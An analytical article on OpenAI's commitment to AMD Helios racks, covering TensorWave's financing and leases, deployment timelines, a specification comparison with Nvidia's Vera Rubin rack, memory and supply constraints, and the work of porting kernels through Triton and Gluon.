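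Debt makes delays expensive. If TensorWave borrowed $6 billion for racks at 10% interest and a site opened three months late, the interest for those months would be $150 million, a third of what it raised in the two rounds, and OpenAI would presumably not be paying yet. Iren, another neocloud, fell behind even with its funding in place, because a customer changed a design and suppliers moved their schedules. CoreWeave, which is much bigger, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

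Musk has warned that industry-wide delays of a few months would require hundreds of billions of dollars in extra cash in 2027. Daniel Newman, who heads the research firm Futurum and owns shares in CoreWeave, Iren and SpaceX, replied that the conditions Musk described were real, but that scaring investors away from small AI clouds was "definitely in his best interest" because SpaceX competes with them for customers.

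### Can TensorWave deliver?

TensorWave opened in 2023 and has never bought from Nvidia. "I don't like buying things from monopolies," its chief executive, Darrick Horton, told the Wall Street Journal. SiliconANGLE's *Data center infrastructure startup TensorWave raises $350M* (2026) lists three working data centers in June, in Arizona, Florida and Pennsylvania, each with about 10,000 AMD processors and 14 megawatts. Their combined capacity is 42 megawatts, but Nexithon Technologies gives 35 megawatts for November. By either figure, the OpenAI contract is for more than ten times the capacity TensorWave runs today.

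The company has 225 employees and expects to have more than 1,000 by the end of 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies. A spokesperson told Forlini that the OpenAI work alone would require it to roughly triple its staff.

TensorWave has built quickly before, on a small scale. TECfusions (2026), the landlord of its Arizona site, reports handing over the first 14.4 megawatts there in less than four months in 2025. TECfusions also plans for TensorWave to grow to 1 gigawatt at a campus near Pittsburgh, which would generate most of its own electricity. That campus could house all the capacity in the OpenAI contract, though neither company has linked the two, and TensorWave's first phase there was only 10 megawatts.

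It is less clear how much data-center capacity TensorWave has. When it announced its funding in June, it claimed to have secured more than 2 gigawatts of long-term capacity. SiliconANGLE reported the same day that TensorWave had signed leases for 500 megawatts, mostly in data centers not yet online, and that Horton hoped to reach 2 gigawatts within a year. The larger figure probably includes options and early agreements. The signed leases would barely cover OpenAI's 457 megawatts, and would fall short if the 500 megawatts include power for cooling.

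In August 2026, TensorWave signed a lease for a data center at Project Matador, a campus that Fermi America is developing in the Texas Panhandle with its own power plants. The deal may still fall through. According to Fermi America's *Fermi Announces Binding Lease Agreement with TensorWave* (2026), Fermi would build a facility with 222 megawatts of total power, enough for "tens of thousands" of AMD GPUs, and hand it over in phases from the second half of 2027. TensorWave would pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years.

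The lease would take effect only once Fermi had the money to build and someone had guaranteed some of TensorWave's obligations. A lender to Fermi would be relying on 15 years of rent from a three-year-old company, so it would want a stronger company to back those payments. AMD, which supplies TensorWave's chips, signed an agreement in October to support the lease with its own credit, according to Fermi America's *Fermi Signs Credit Support Agreement with AMD and Announces Partnership* (2026).

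The 31 October deadline passed with conditions still unmet, according to Fermi America's *Fermi Provides Update on Lease Agreement as Parties Work Toward Closing* (2026). On 12 November, four days before TensorWave announced the OpenAI contract, Fermi America's *Fermi Announces New Agreements with Investment-Grade Hyperscaler* (2026) reported that both the lease and AMD's support for it had ended. Fermi gave no reason. The hyperscaler, a large cloud company with a strong credit rating, is preparing to take 600 megawatts at the same campus and committed more than $200 million up front. The Financial Times has identified it as Amazon, according to Asianet Newsable's *FRMI Stock Jumps After Fermi Secures $200M Prepayment With ‘Unnamed Hyperscaler’*.

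Nobody has said that the Texas site was meant for OpenAI, and it would have opened too late to provide the first capacity. TensorWave presumably had other sites in mind when it signed with OpenAI. But the episode shows its disadvantage against Amazon, which can pay in advance and build for itself. TensorWave needed AMD's credit to rent a building and still lost the building. If its other landlords also want 15-year leases, TensorWave will owe rent for nine years after OpenAI's commitment ends.

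AMD is an investor in TensorWave as well as a supplier, because its venture arm, AMD Ventures, co-led the company's $350 million round. The investment is small compared with the cost of the racks, so it can't have paid for many of them. AMD's willingness to guarantee leases matters more. If it guarantees leases for other TensorWave sites too, the OpenAI contract becomes safer for lenders and AMD takes on more of the risk that TensorWave fails.

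### AMD racks at OpenAI so far

AMD can report revenue from a rack before OpenAI can use it, because someone still has to install the rack, connect power and cooling, and get OpenAI's models running on it. Public sources document some of these steps better than others.

| Date | What happened or is planned | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AMD and OpenAI plan to start deploying the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026 | Announced |
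| By July 2026 | OpenAI has worked on early Helios systems for several months | Testing |
| July to September 2026 | AMD begins volume shipments of the MI455X | Shipped |
| By 3 November 2026 | OpenAI and four other customers have their first Helios racks online | Installed; customers running models |
| First half of 2027 | TensorWave opens its first capacity for OpenAI | Announced |
| Early 2028 | TensorWave completes the 457 megawatts | Announced |

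In July, AMD described the early systems as a way for OpenAI to prepare its software before the main deployment. Engineers from both companies were tuning models on them and fixing bugs together. OpenAI expected to start bringing Helios online through "multiple deployment partners" in the second half of 2026 and to speed up the rollout throughout 2027.

The evidence that this has begun comes from AMD's call with analysts on 3 November. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle "brought their first Helios racks online quickly". Su added that customers were running their latest models on the racks with very strong performance.

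This is good evidence that AMD's new hardware works outside its own laboratories, but weaker evidence about OpenAI. Su gave no number of racks for any customer, so "first racks" could mean a few dozen machines. She also didn't say whether OpenAI was using them to answer ChatGPT users or only for trials.

AMD's revenue limits how much capacity it could have shipped. Its data-center business brought in $8.5 billion in the quarter to 26 September. Even if all of that had come from Helios racks at $10 billion per gigawatt, AMD would have shipped only 0.85 gigawatts to all customers. Much of the revenue came from server processors, and volume shipments of the MI455X only began during the quarter. OpenAI's share must have been far below a gigawatt, and the capacity already running for it was smaller still.

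OpenAI's first racks also can't be part of the capacity TensorWave has just promised, which doesn't open until 2027, so someone else must be hosting them. Microsoft and Oracle are the most likely candidates, since both already rent computing to OpenAI and had Helios racks online by November. But they have many other customers, so their AMD purchases can't all be counted toward OpenAI's total. The partners have not named any neocloud other than TensorWave that will supply OpenAI with AMD capacity.

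Deployment of the first gigawatt began in the second half of 2026, as OpenAI had promised. Nothing public points to a missed deadline, but the companies never published a completion date, so only the start could be checked. If the first gigawatt needs all of TensorWave's capacity, it won't be complete until early 2028, about a year and a half after AMD started shipping. It could be complete sooner if Microsoft, Oracle or others install more than the remaining 543 megawatts during 2027.

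### AMD's plans for 2027

Kovar reports that AMD and its customers plan to deploy roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027, far more than this year. Asked whether the customers would have the land and financing, Su said AMD had planned the expansion with them and knew which data centers the GPUs were going to.

AMD's total revenue was $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier, and the company expects about $17 billion in the fourth, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%*. Su forecast growth of more than 80% in 2027. She expects server processor revenue to double and AI revenue to grow faster than AMD had projected three months earlier.

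Based on AMD's recent sales, 80% growth would bring annual revenue to about $100 billion. Three gigawatts of racks would bring in $30 billion to $50 billion at the prices estimated earlier, so the forecast depends heavily on customers' buildings being ready. Su's answer about land and power is somewhat reassuring, because AMD can see its customers' plans. But AMD had agreed to support the Texas lease three weeks before that call, and nine days after the call the lease had fallen through.

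OpenAI will also have to share AMD's output with Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic plans to start deploying its first gigawatt of Helios racks in the first half of 2027, according to *Anthropic to Deploy 2 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs* (2026). TensorWave needs its first racks for OpenAI at the same time. Fakti.bg reports that Su has confirmed demand exceeds supply. If AMD falls short of its 3 gigawatts, it will have to decide which customers get their racks late.

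### Five more gigawatts by October 2030

The share warrant expires on 5 October 2030. If OpenAI's partners finish buying the first gigawatt in the middle of 2027, they will have a little over three years to buy the other five, or about 1.5 gigawatts a year. If the first gigawatt takes until the end of March 2028, they will have two and a half years and will need to buy 2 gigawatts a year from AMD alone, which is slightly more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

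OpenAI would need about 12 more contracts the size of TensorWave's, minus whatever its unnamed partners have already agreed to buy.

Building at that speed is possible. Musk claims that SpaceX is adding about half a gigawatt of AI computing a month, or 6 gigawatts a year. He considers electricity a tighter limit than chip supply, and Horton has also called power the critical constraint. But SpaceX can raise far more money than TensorWave can. In November, SpaceX was selling about $44 billion of debt for AI equipment, nearly 100 times what TensorWave raised in its two rounds.

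OpenAI's other commitments will compete with the AMD deployment for sites, electricity and money. According to Fakti.bg, Huang announced in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts of computing infrastructure with Nvidia by 2030, twice the AMD figure. OpenAI's partners may be able to accommodate both. If they can't, an obvious cut would be the five gigawatts of AMD hardware that OpenAI isn't obliged to buy, although it would give up AMD shares by doing so.

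OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that several chipmakers are planning their production around the same few customers. He argued that the chipmakers may be counting on more orders than those customers can place, because there is a limit to how fast the industry can open new data centers. Altman was talking about the industry in general, but AMD's forecasts depend on these same customers.

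The warrant's purchase target is based on chips that OpenAI and its partners have bought, so the last racks might count even if they haven't been switched on by October 2030. That gives OpenAI a little slack on construction, though it must still meet separate technical and commercial conditions before it can claim the shares. It has less slack on signing contracts. TensorWave expects to complete its deal well over a year after announcing it. If later suppliers take as long, OpenAI would have to sign its last AMD contracts by about mid-2029.

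## AMD's Helios rack compared with Nvidia's

OpenAI has committed to only the first gigawatt of AMD's chips. Whether it buys the other five gigawatts will depend partly on how Helios compares with the Nvidia rack that OpenAI's cloud suppliers could install instead. That rack is now the Vera Rubin NVL72, which succeeds the GB300 NVL72 and combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs.

### Why 72 GPUs share a rack

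To answer quickly, a model needs its parameters, also called weights, in the GPUs' own memory. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte. An MI455X holds 432 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill more than two GPUs. Each conversation's KV cache also needs memory, and the caches for thousands of long conversations at once can take up far more than the weights.

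Engineers therefore split a model across many GPUs. One common method is to cut each large table of weights into pieces and give each GPU one piece. Each GPU does its part of a multiplication, and the GPUs must combine their results before any of them can start on the next layer. Many of the largest models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or "experts". If the experts sit on different GPUs, each token's data has to travel to the right GPUs and back at layer after layer. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026), a technical blog post, lists both methods among the work that benefits from faster links within a rack.

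This traffic can slow a model down, because the links are much slower than the memory. By AMD's figures, an MI455X can read its own memory at 23.3 terabytes a second. It can send data to other GPUs in its rack at 1.8 terabytes a second, and to other racks at 0.3. (Chipmakers usually add the two directions together and quote 3.6 and 0.6.) Sending data to another GPU in the rack takes about 13 times as long as reading it from memory, and sending it to another rack takes about 78 times as long. A model split across two racks can easily spend much of its time waiting for the network.

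The fast links of AMD's previous AI GPU, the MI355X, joined only eight chips. Beyond those eight, the bandwidth per GPU fell from 1.07 terabytes a second to 0.1. Nvidia was already selling racks that joined 72 GPUs. TECHnalysis analyst Bob O'Donnell argues that AMD was at a real disadvantage without a rack of its own (O'Donnell, in *AMD's Helios rack is finally shipping*).

### Inside a Helios rack

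A Helios cabinet is 1.2 meters wide, about twice the usual width, and follows a design that Meta contributed to an open hardware group, according to AMD (2025). It holds 18 compute trays and six switch trays. Each compute tray carries four MI455X GPUs and one AMD EPYC server processor, all liquid-cooled.

The MI455X is a package of many smaller chips. Eight of them do the arithmetic, two hold cache memory and pass data around, and two more handle connections to the outside. Around them sit 12 stacks of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. Chips and Cheese, a site that analyzes processors, explains where the memory bandwidth comes from. Each stack has 2,048 data connections, and each connection carries about 7.6 billion bits a second:

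12 × 2,048 × 7.6 billion ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 23.3 terabytes a second

The EPYC processor in each tray schedules the GPUs' work, prepares their inputs and handles storage. It also has 1 terabyte of ordinary memory, which can hold KV caches that the GPUs aren't using, such as those of an AI agent waiting for a program to finish.

GPUs within the rack exchange data through UALink, an open standard that lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly. AMD sends this traffic over Ethernet lanes. Each GPU has 36 links, three to each of the rack's 12 switches, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch.

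AMD gives several reasons for using switches. Two GPUs exchanging a lot of data can use all 36 links at once, whereas two MI355X GPUs had a single link of 0.153 terabytes a second between them. Every route is equally fast, which makes it easier for software to schedule work. If a switch fails, each GPU loses only a twelfth of its links. A failed compute tray is more disruptive because the job running on it may have to restart from its last saved state, but the other jobs in the rack can continue.

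Helios uses ordinary Ethernet between racks, with up to three network cards per GPU. AMD presents this design as a way to avoid lock-in, because many companies sell Ethernet equipment, while Nvidia owns NVLink, which connects the GPUs in its racks. But an Nvidia GPU can't join a Helios rack's shared memory, so the open standards do more to limit OpenAI's dependence on AMD than on Nvidia. Helios's wide cabinet also creates a small lock-in, since a hall laid out for Nvidia's narrower racks would probably need a new floor plan.

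### Helios and Vera Rubin on paper

The table uses figures AMD (2026) published when it launched Helios in July and figures from Nvidia's current specification page. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. All the speeds are theoretical peaks, and the power figures are estimates.

| Per rack | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 31 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
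| GPU memory bandwidth | 1,678 terabytes a second | 1,400 terabytes a second |
| 4-bit arithmetic (dense) | 2,900 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| 8-bit arithmetic (dense) | 1,450 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| 16-bit arithmetic (dense) | 362 petaflops | 288 petaflops |
| Links within the rack | 260 terabytes a second | 216 terabytes a second |
| Links between racks | 43 terabytes a second | 32.4 terabytes a second |
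| Processors' own memory | 18 terabytes | up to 54 terabytes |
| Links between processors and GPUs | 18 terabytes a second | 65 terabytes a second |
| Power | about 245 kilowatts (unofficial) | about 180 kilowatts (derived below) |

Helios leads Nvidia's rack on every measure that involves only the GPUs. It has 50% more memory, about 20% more memory bandwidth and 15% faster 4-bit arithmetic.

Helios is 15% faster at arithmetic when compared with Vera Rubin's 2,520 petaflops, a "dense" figure, meaning that the GPU does every calculation in full. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" figure of 3,600 petaflops for 4-bit inference, which applies only if the GPU can skip part of the work. If OpenAI's models allow that without losing accuracy, Vera Rubin is 24% faster than Helios running at its dense speed.

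Helios gained most of its lead in memory bandwidth only in September 2026, when Nvidia lowered its own figures without announcing the change. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), Nvidia's target for each Rubin GPU rose from 13 terabytes a second in March 2025 to 20.5 that September and 22 in January 2026, then fell to 19.2. AMD had previewed the MI455X at 19.6 and launched it at 23.3. In January, TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) reported that Nvidia had overtaken AMD.

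A Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4 and the MI455X has 12, so each connection on Rubin has to run faster to reach the same total bandwidth. The industry standard for HBM4 is 8 billion bits a second per connection. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia asked memory makers for speeds well above that to catch up with AMD, and the memory makers struggled to deliver them. SemiAnalysis expected the first Rubin GPUs shipped to reach about 20 terabytes a second, close to the figure Nvidia now publishes.

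Nvidia cut the speed of its NVLink connections by about 17% at the same time. In *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, the German site Hardwareluxx attributes the cut to trouble keeping the electrical signals clean at the original speed. AMD's links are supposed to run at the speed Nvidia abandoned, and AMD has much less experience with racks of this kind. AMD's memory speed looks safer, because the MI455X needs only 7.6 billion bits a second per connection, which is within the standard.

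Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has up to three times as much processor memory as Helios, and about 3.5 times the bandwidth between processors and GPUs. This matters for agents, because a service that moves idle conversations out of GPU memory has to bring them back quickly. Helios has more GPU memory, but Vera Rubin has more memory in total, with up to 75 terabytes compared with 49.

Power is the least certain comparison, and it matters because OpenAI's contract is measured in gigawatts. The 245-kilowatt figure for Helios comes from AlgeriaTech, a news site with no obvious inside knowledge, and may be a maximum rather than typical use. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site of its own design can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which comes to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts for 72 GPUs. But Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised the GPU's maximum power to 2.3 kilowatts. At that level, the GPUs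 alone would need 166 of the 180 kilowatts, so Nvidia probably based its site figure on GPUs running below their maximum.

Taken at face value, these power estimates reverse part of the comparison. Vera Rubin would have about 14% more memory bandwidth and 18% more dense 4-bit arithmetic per kilowatt than Helios, while Helios's lead in GPU memory would be only 10%. The real difference in power draw is probably smaller, since the Helios figure looks like a maximum and the Nvidia figure doesn't. Still, if AMD's racks draw more power, comparing rack to rack overstates AMD's advantage. The Helios estimate would also put the number of GPUs in TensorWave's contract near the bottom of the range estimated earlier.

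### How memory bandwidth limits speed

A model produces text one token at a time, and for each new token the GPUs have to read its weights from memory. A model can't generate text faster than its GPUs can do this. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, spread evenly over the 72 GPUs of a Helios rack, and that every token uses all of them:

72 × 23.3 terabytes a second ≈ 1,678 terabytes a second

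1 terabyte ÷ 1,678 terabytes a second ≈ 0.6 milliseconds

A single user could therefore get at most about 1,700 tokens a second. At the 19.6 terabytes a second that AMD originally previewed, each read of the weights would take 0.7 milliseconds, about the same as on Vera Rubin today. A mixture-of-experts model can generate tokens faster for one user because it reads only some of its weights for each token. Engineers can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large one check them all in a single read.

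No company would give a whole rack to one user. Once a GPU has read some weights, it can use them for hundreds of conversations at the same time, so the cost of reading them is shared. Each conversation has its own KV cache, though, and the GPUs must read that separately. With many users, the caches become the main burden. (A mixture-of-experts model also loses much of its advantage, since among hundreds of tokens some will need almost every expert.)

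Suppose each conversation has a 10-gigabyte KV cache and each rack handles as many conversations as fit in its memory alongside the 1 terabyte of weights.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that fit | 3,000 | 1,970 |
| Time to read all memory once | 18.5 milliseconds | 14.8 milliseconds |
| Tokens a second for each user | 54 | 68 |
| Tokens a second for the whole rack | 162,000 | 133,000 |

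With 50% more memory, Helios can serve about 50% more conversations, but its total output is only 22% higher, which is close to its lead in bandwidth. At that load, its users would also get slower answers, because the GPUs must read more data for each token. If Helios served only 1,970 conversations, each user would get 81 tokens a second, 20% more than on Vera Rubin. The extra memory is most useful when conversations are so long that few fit, or when users don't mind waiting.

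Real systems do much worse than this, partly because of the links. If a model has 60 layers and its GPUs exchange results twice in each layer, exchanges of 5 microseconds each add 0.6 milliseconds to every token, which is as long as it takes to read the 1 terabyte of weights. Some experts also get more tokens than others, so the other GPUs have to wait for those that hold the busiest experts. Memory never quite reaches its peak speed, and each kernel takes a moment to start. In Epoch AI's check, the GB300 delivered about half of its predicted output, which suggests how much these losses can add up to.

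Software efficiency can therefore matter more than a 20% lead in bandwidth. Nvidia's engineers have made this argument too, TechRadar reports. They agree that memory limits the speed of generating text, but say performance depends on how well kernels use it. They have an interest in saying so, since Nvidia's peak bandwidth is now lower, but their argument is arithmetically sound. Helios would be the slower rack if AMD's software reached less than about five-sixths of the efficiency of Nvidia's.

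Memory bandwidth matters less when a model reads a long prompt, because it can process many tokens at once and reuse each weight. Arithmetic speed is then usually the limit, as it often is in training. In 16-bit arithmetic, the MI455X has more memory bandwidth per calculation than its predecessor, the MI355X, because arithmetic speed doubled while bandwidth rose 2.9-fold. ServeTheHome praises this gain, which is unusual for a new generation, but it doesn't extend to 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Those formats became four times as fast, so the MI455X has about a quarter less bandwidth per calculation in them than the MI355X. Companies increasingly serve large models in these smaller formats, so memory bandwidth will often be the limit on the new chip too.

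### The companies' performance claims

AMD claims that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin, which would make each token about 23% cheaper. This figure is based on estimates rather than a side-by-side test. AMD's staff estimated how fast each rack would run Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, with about 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. They then combined those speeds with a projection of what customers would pay per hour for each company's GPUs. AMD also claims that Helios has higher throughput, based on a comparison of its own modeled figures with Nvidia's modeled figures.

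Nvidia uses the same model and the same input and output lengths for its headline claim that Vera Rubin produces tokens at one-tenth the cost of the GB200 NVL72. This is also a projection, and it compares Vera Rubin only with Nvidia's own older rack. Nvidia did not change the cost claim when it lowered its bandwidth figures, and according to TechRadar, it has not said whether it repeated the calculation.

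None of these figures comes from independent testing. In July, O'Donnell was still waiting for third-party benchmarks of Helios, and TechRadar noted in the autumn that neither company's bandwidth figures came from benchmarks.

AMD made its estimates before Nvidia lowered its specifications, so Helios may be further ahead than AMD calculated. Its lead could also be smaller, because modeling tends to miss the delays that appear when thousands of requests arrive at a real rack, and AMD has had less time than Nvidia to reduce those delays in its software. Agents also often work with inputs several times longer than 32,000 tokens, which makes GPU memory more valuable, but also processor memory, where Nvidia leads.

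AMD assumed general market prices when it calculated tokens per dollar, so even an accurate figure would not reflect OpenAI's costs. The value of OpenAI's warrant for AMD shares can easily outweigh a 30% difference in tokens per dollar. Helios could therefore be somewhat slower than Vera Rubin and still cost OpenAI less, as long as AMD's share price does not fall too far.

An independent test would need to compare the racks on the same model, at the same precision and at the same speed per user. As the example above shows, a rack can produce more tokens in total by serving more users, each more slowly, so a vendor can pick the speed at which its own rack looks best. AMD claims a lead at low, medium and high speeds per user, which would be impressive if measurements confirmed it.

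Both companies also offer extra hardware for customers who want very fast answers. Nvidia sells racks of Groq 3 LPX chips to work alongside Vera Rubin, and AMD has partnered with the chip startup Cerebras to place Cerebras systems next to Helios. A buyer may therefore be choosing between pairs of systems, which makes the comparison even harder.

### From static display to working racks

AMD first showed Helios in public in October 2025, as a static display. The next month, AMD (2025) said Oracle would start deploying 50,000 MI450 GPUs, enough for about 690 Helios racks, in the third quarter of 2026.

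On 23 July 2026, Su announced that Helios was in full production and that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*. AMD began volume shipments that quarter, as scheduled. Meta said in late October that its racks were running, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *AMD'nin veri merkezi gelirleri ikiye katlandı, hisseleri yükseldi* (2026). Su expected deployments to rise markedly in the fourth quarter, according to Sina's Chinese report *AMD苏姿丰：Helios机架已落地五大AI巨头 第四季度将启动交付放量* (2026).

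Helios is AMD's first full AI rack, and AMD may soon run into problems like those Nvidia had with its early GB200 racks. Nvidia has had time to fix many of these problems, since Vera Rubin is the third generation of its rack design. Delivering thousands of racks is much harder than delivering a few early ones, so the first half of 2027, when Anthropic and TensorWave both expect large deliveries, will be a much harder test of Helios than anything so far.

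Nvidia also moved faster this year. By August, Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft, TechRadar reports. Vera Rubin brought Nvidia $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than twice what AMD's whole data-center business earned in its third quarter.

The next generation may be different. Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with larger racks of a GPU called Rubin Ultra in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, SemiAnalysis reported that these racks had been delayed to 2028, and Nvidia responded that its roadmap was intact but didn't directly address the delay. AMD's next generation is the MI500, and Sachin Katti, OpenAI's vice president of compute strategy, said in July that OpenAI plans to use it. If Nvidia's racks are delayed and AMD's aren't,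 OpenAI will have a good technical reason to buy more than the first gigawatt from AMD, but AMD's racks could just as easily be the ones delayed.

### The same factory and the same memory makers

AMD and Nvidia design their GPUs, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC manufactures them. TSMC also makes Helios's EPYC processors. According to Jon Peddie Research, TSMC makes the arithmetic chips in AMD's MI455X on its 2-nanometer process and the cache chips on a version of its 3-nanometer process. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that Nvidia's Rubin GPU also uses a 3-nanometer process.

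Nvidia and AMD use different manufacturing processes, which gives OpenAI a little protection against shortages. A shortage of 3-nanometer capacity would limit Nvidia's GPUs directly, while AMD needs that capacity for only some of its chips. But an earthquake or a blockade that stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan would cut off both suppliers, so OpenAI couldn't protect itself by moving orders from Nvidia to AMD.

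The finished chips then need advanced packaging, which joins them to each other and to the memory stacks with dense wiring. AMD uses TSMC's CoWoS-L technology for the MI455X, and Nvidia uses the same family of technology for its data-center GPUs. If TSMC can't package enough chips, both companies ship fewer GPUs, even if TSMC has made enough chips.

Memory is probably the tightest limit for the next few years. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and Tom's Hardware cites a Digitimes report that they are sold out through 2027. SK hynix's chief executive expects the shortage to be worst in 2027 and supply to remain limited until 2030. Nvidia originally showed Rubin Ultra with 1 terabyte of memory but has reportedly tested versions with 192 or 256 gigabytes.

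In this shortage, AMD may be able to use HBM4 stacks that are too slow for Nvidia, because its design can run memory at standard speed. SemiAnalysis believed Micron was effectively out of the running to supply HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin, so Micron might be willing to supply AMD. But a Helios rack needs 864 stacks, compared with 576 for a Vera Rubin rack. At 245 kilowatts a rack, a gigawatt of Helios racks would need about 3.5 million stacks.

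Each memory stack supplies about 1.9 terabytes a second in AMD's MI455X and 2.4 in Nvidia's Rubin GPU. If memory limits how many GPUs the industry can build, a stack that goes to AMD instead of Nvidia adds somewhat less bandwidth to the world's supply, unless it was too slow for Nvidia to use.

AMD has been trying to secure wafers, packaging and memory for its planned growth in 2027, DonanımHaber reports. It is competing with Nvidia, a much larger buyer, which in July expanded its partnership with SK hynix into a $500 billion agreement that includes long-term memory supply.

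OpenAI can still benefit from having two suppliers during a shortage. Nvidia and AMD each reserve memory and manufacturing capacity in advance, so by buying from both, OpenAI could get more chips than Nvidia alone would have sold it, even if the industry built no more in total. Other buyers would then get fewer, and some of them are also signing contracts with AMD.

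## Running OpenAI's models on AMD chips

An AMD rack is useful to OpenAI only if OpenAI's models run correctly and fast on it. Most of a model's code can stay the same, because researchers usually write it in Python with PyTorch, a library that supports both AMD and Nvidia GPUs. A line that multiplies two matrices, for example, looks the same for either. But engineers have to retune or rewrite kernels, and a compiler has to turn them into instructions for AMD's chips. RCCL, AMD's library for moving data between GPUs, has to replace Nvidia's NCCL. Engineers then have to check that the model still gives the same results, and adapt the serving software that groups users' requests and manages their KV caches.

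Code written directly for CUDA must be translated before it can run on AMD chips. AMD's HIPify tools replace CUDA calls with equivalents in HIP, ROCm's programming layer. OpenAI can avoid some of that work because it has its own language for writing kernels, Triton.

### Attention, from Python to machine instructions

Attention is the operation that lets a model use earlier text. For each new token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query (Q) and compares it with a key (K) for every earlier token. The closer the match, the more of that token's value (V) goes into the output (O):

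O = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The KV cache stores the keys and values.

In Triton, a programmer can write this as a short Python function that works on tiles, blocks of numbers small enough to fit in the chip's fastest memory. The function loads the keys for, say, 128 tokens, multiplies them by the queries, updates the softmax, loads the matching values, multiplies again and moves to the next tile. The programmer doesn't specify which of the GPU's thousands of threads handles each number.

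Triton's compiler works that out. It then converts the code to the internal format of LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit, and LLVM produces assembly code for the chip.

| | Nvidia Blackwell | AMD MI450 Series |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Triton | Triton |
| Compiler format | LLVM IR | LLVM IR |
| Assembly language | PTX, which Nvidia's own assembler converts to machine code | AMDGCN |
| Fetching a tile into on-chip memory | `cp.async.bulk.tensor` | `tensor_load_to_lds` |
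| Multiplying two tiles | `tcgen05.mma` | `v_wmma_scale_f32_16x16x128_f8f6f4` |
| Software that starts the kernel | CUDA driver | HIP runtime, part of ROCm |

*Attention Decode on AMD MI450 GPUs* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists the instructions the chip runs to process one tile of 128 tokens in 8-bit numbers. Two instructions fetch the keys and values, 96 move them from on-chip memory into registers, 16 multiply matrices, and 200 handle the softmax and related arithmetic. AMD's matrix multiplication instruction multiplies a 16-by-128 block by a 128-by-16 block, which takes 32,768 multiplications.

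The order of these instructions greatly affects the kernel's speed. The same engineers roughly estimate that the arithmetic for a tile takes 320 clock cycles if the chip overlaps it well, and that fetching a tile takes about 1,000. If the kernel requests each tile one step ahead, it waits about 680 cycles for the data. Requesting tiles two steps ahead cuts the wait to about 360 cycles (1,000 − 2 × 320) without changing the result. With this and other changes, the engineers' kernel reached 85% of the MI450's peak memory bandwidth.

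### Triton and Gluon

Philippe Tillet, who works at OpenAI, created Triton so that people could write fast kernels without being experts in CUDA. According to *Triton (OpenAI GPU Programming Language)*, a reference page from April 2026, Triton is now the dominant way to write custom deep-learning operations and the main kernel language of PyTorch's compiler. Programmers choose the algorithm, the tile size and a few settings, such as how many tiles ahead to fetch. Triton's compiler arranges the memory accesses and spreads the work over the threads.

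OpenAI developed Gluon for cases where the compiler's choices aren't good enough. It shares Triton's front end and back end but skips the optimizing layer between them, Suiche explains in *Gluon*. The programmer has to specify which thread holds which number, when each piece of data moves and how many registers the kernel can use.

AMD's *From Naive to Near-Peak* shows how much this control can improve performance. It describes ten Gluon versions of a 16-bit matrix multiplication on an MI355 GPU. The first version was correct and ran at 520 teraflops (trillion calculations a second), and the last reached 1,489. The engineers copied data straight into on-chip memory, fetched it further ahead, and placed neighboring tiles on the same one of the GPU's eight arithmetic chips so that they could share a cache. One change removed a copying step but made the kernel 73% slower, because the kernel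 then needed more registers than the chip had and had to move 99 values to slower memory on every pass.

Most of those gains depend on details of AMD's chip, so a Gluon kernel doesn't move easily between Nvidia and AMD, even though it frees OpenAI from CUDA. According to AMD, Tillet said at its July 2026 event that OpenAI uses Triton for research, where speed of development matters most, and Gluon for performance-sensitive work such as inference. Inference is otherwise the easiest work to move to a second supplier, but it is also the work most likely to need separate code for each chip.

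### Why portable code can run slowly

A kernel's settings usually suit the chip it was tuned on. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta and AMD moved the training of Meta's recommendation models from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a hardware unit for fetching tiles of data, so Triton kernels for them often prefetch tiles four to seven stages ahead. The MI350X has no such unit and usually does best with about two stages. It also runs threads in groups of 64, compared with 32 on Nvidia's GPUs. One of Meta's attention kernels took 1.47 milliseconds when first ported and 0.59 after engineers retuned it, which made it faster than the B200 version.

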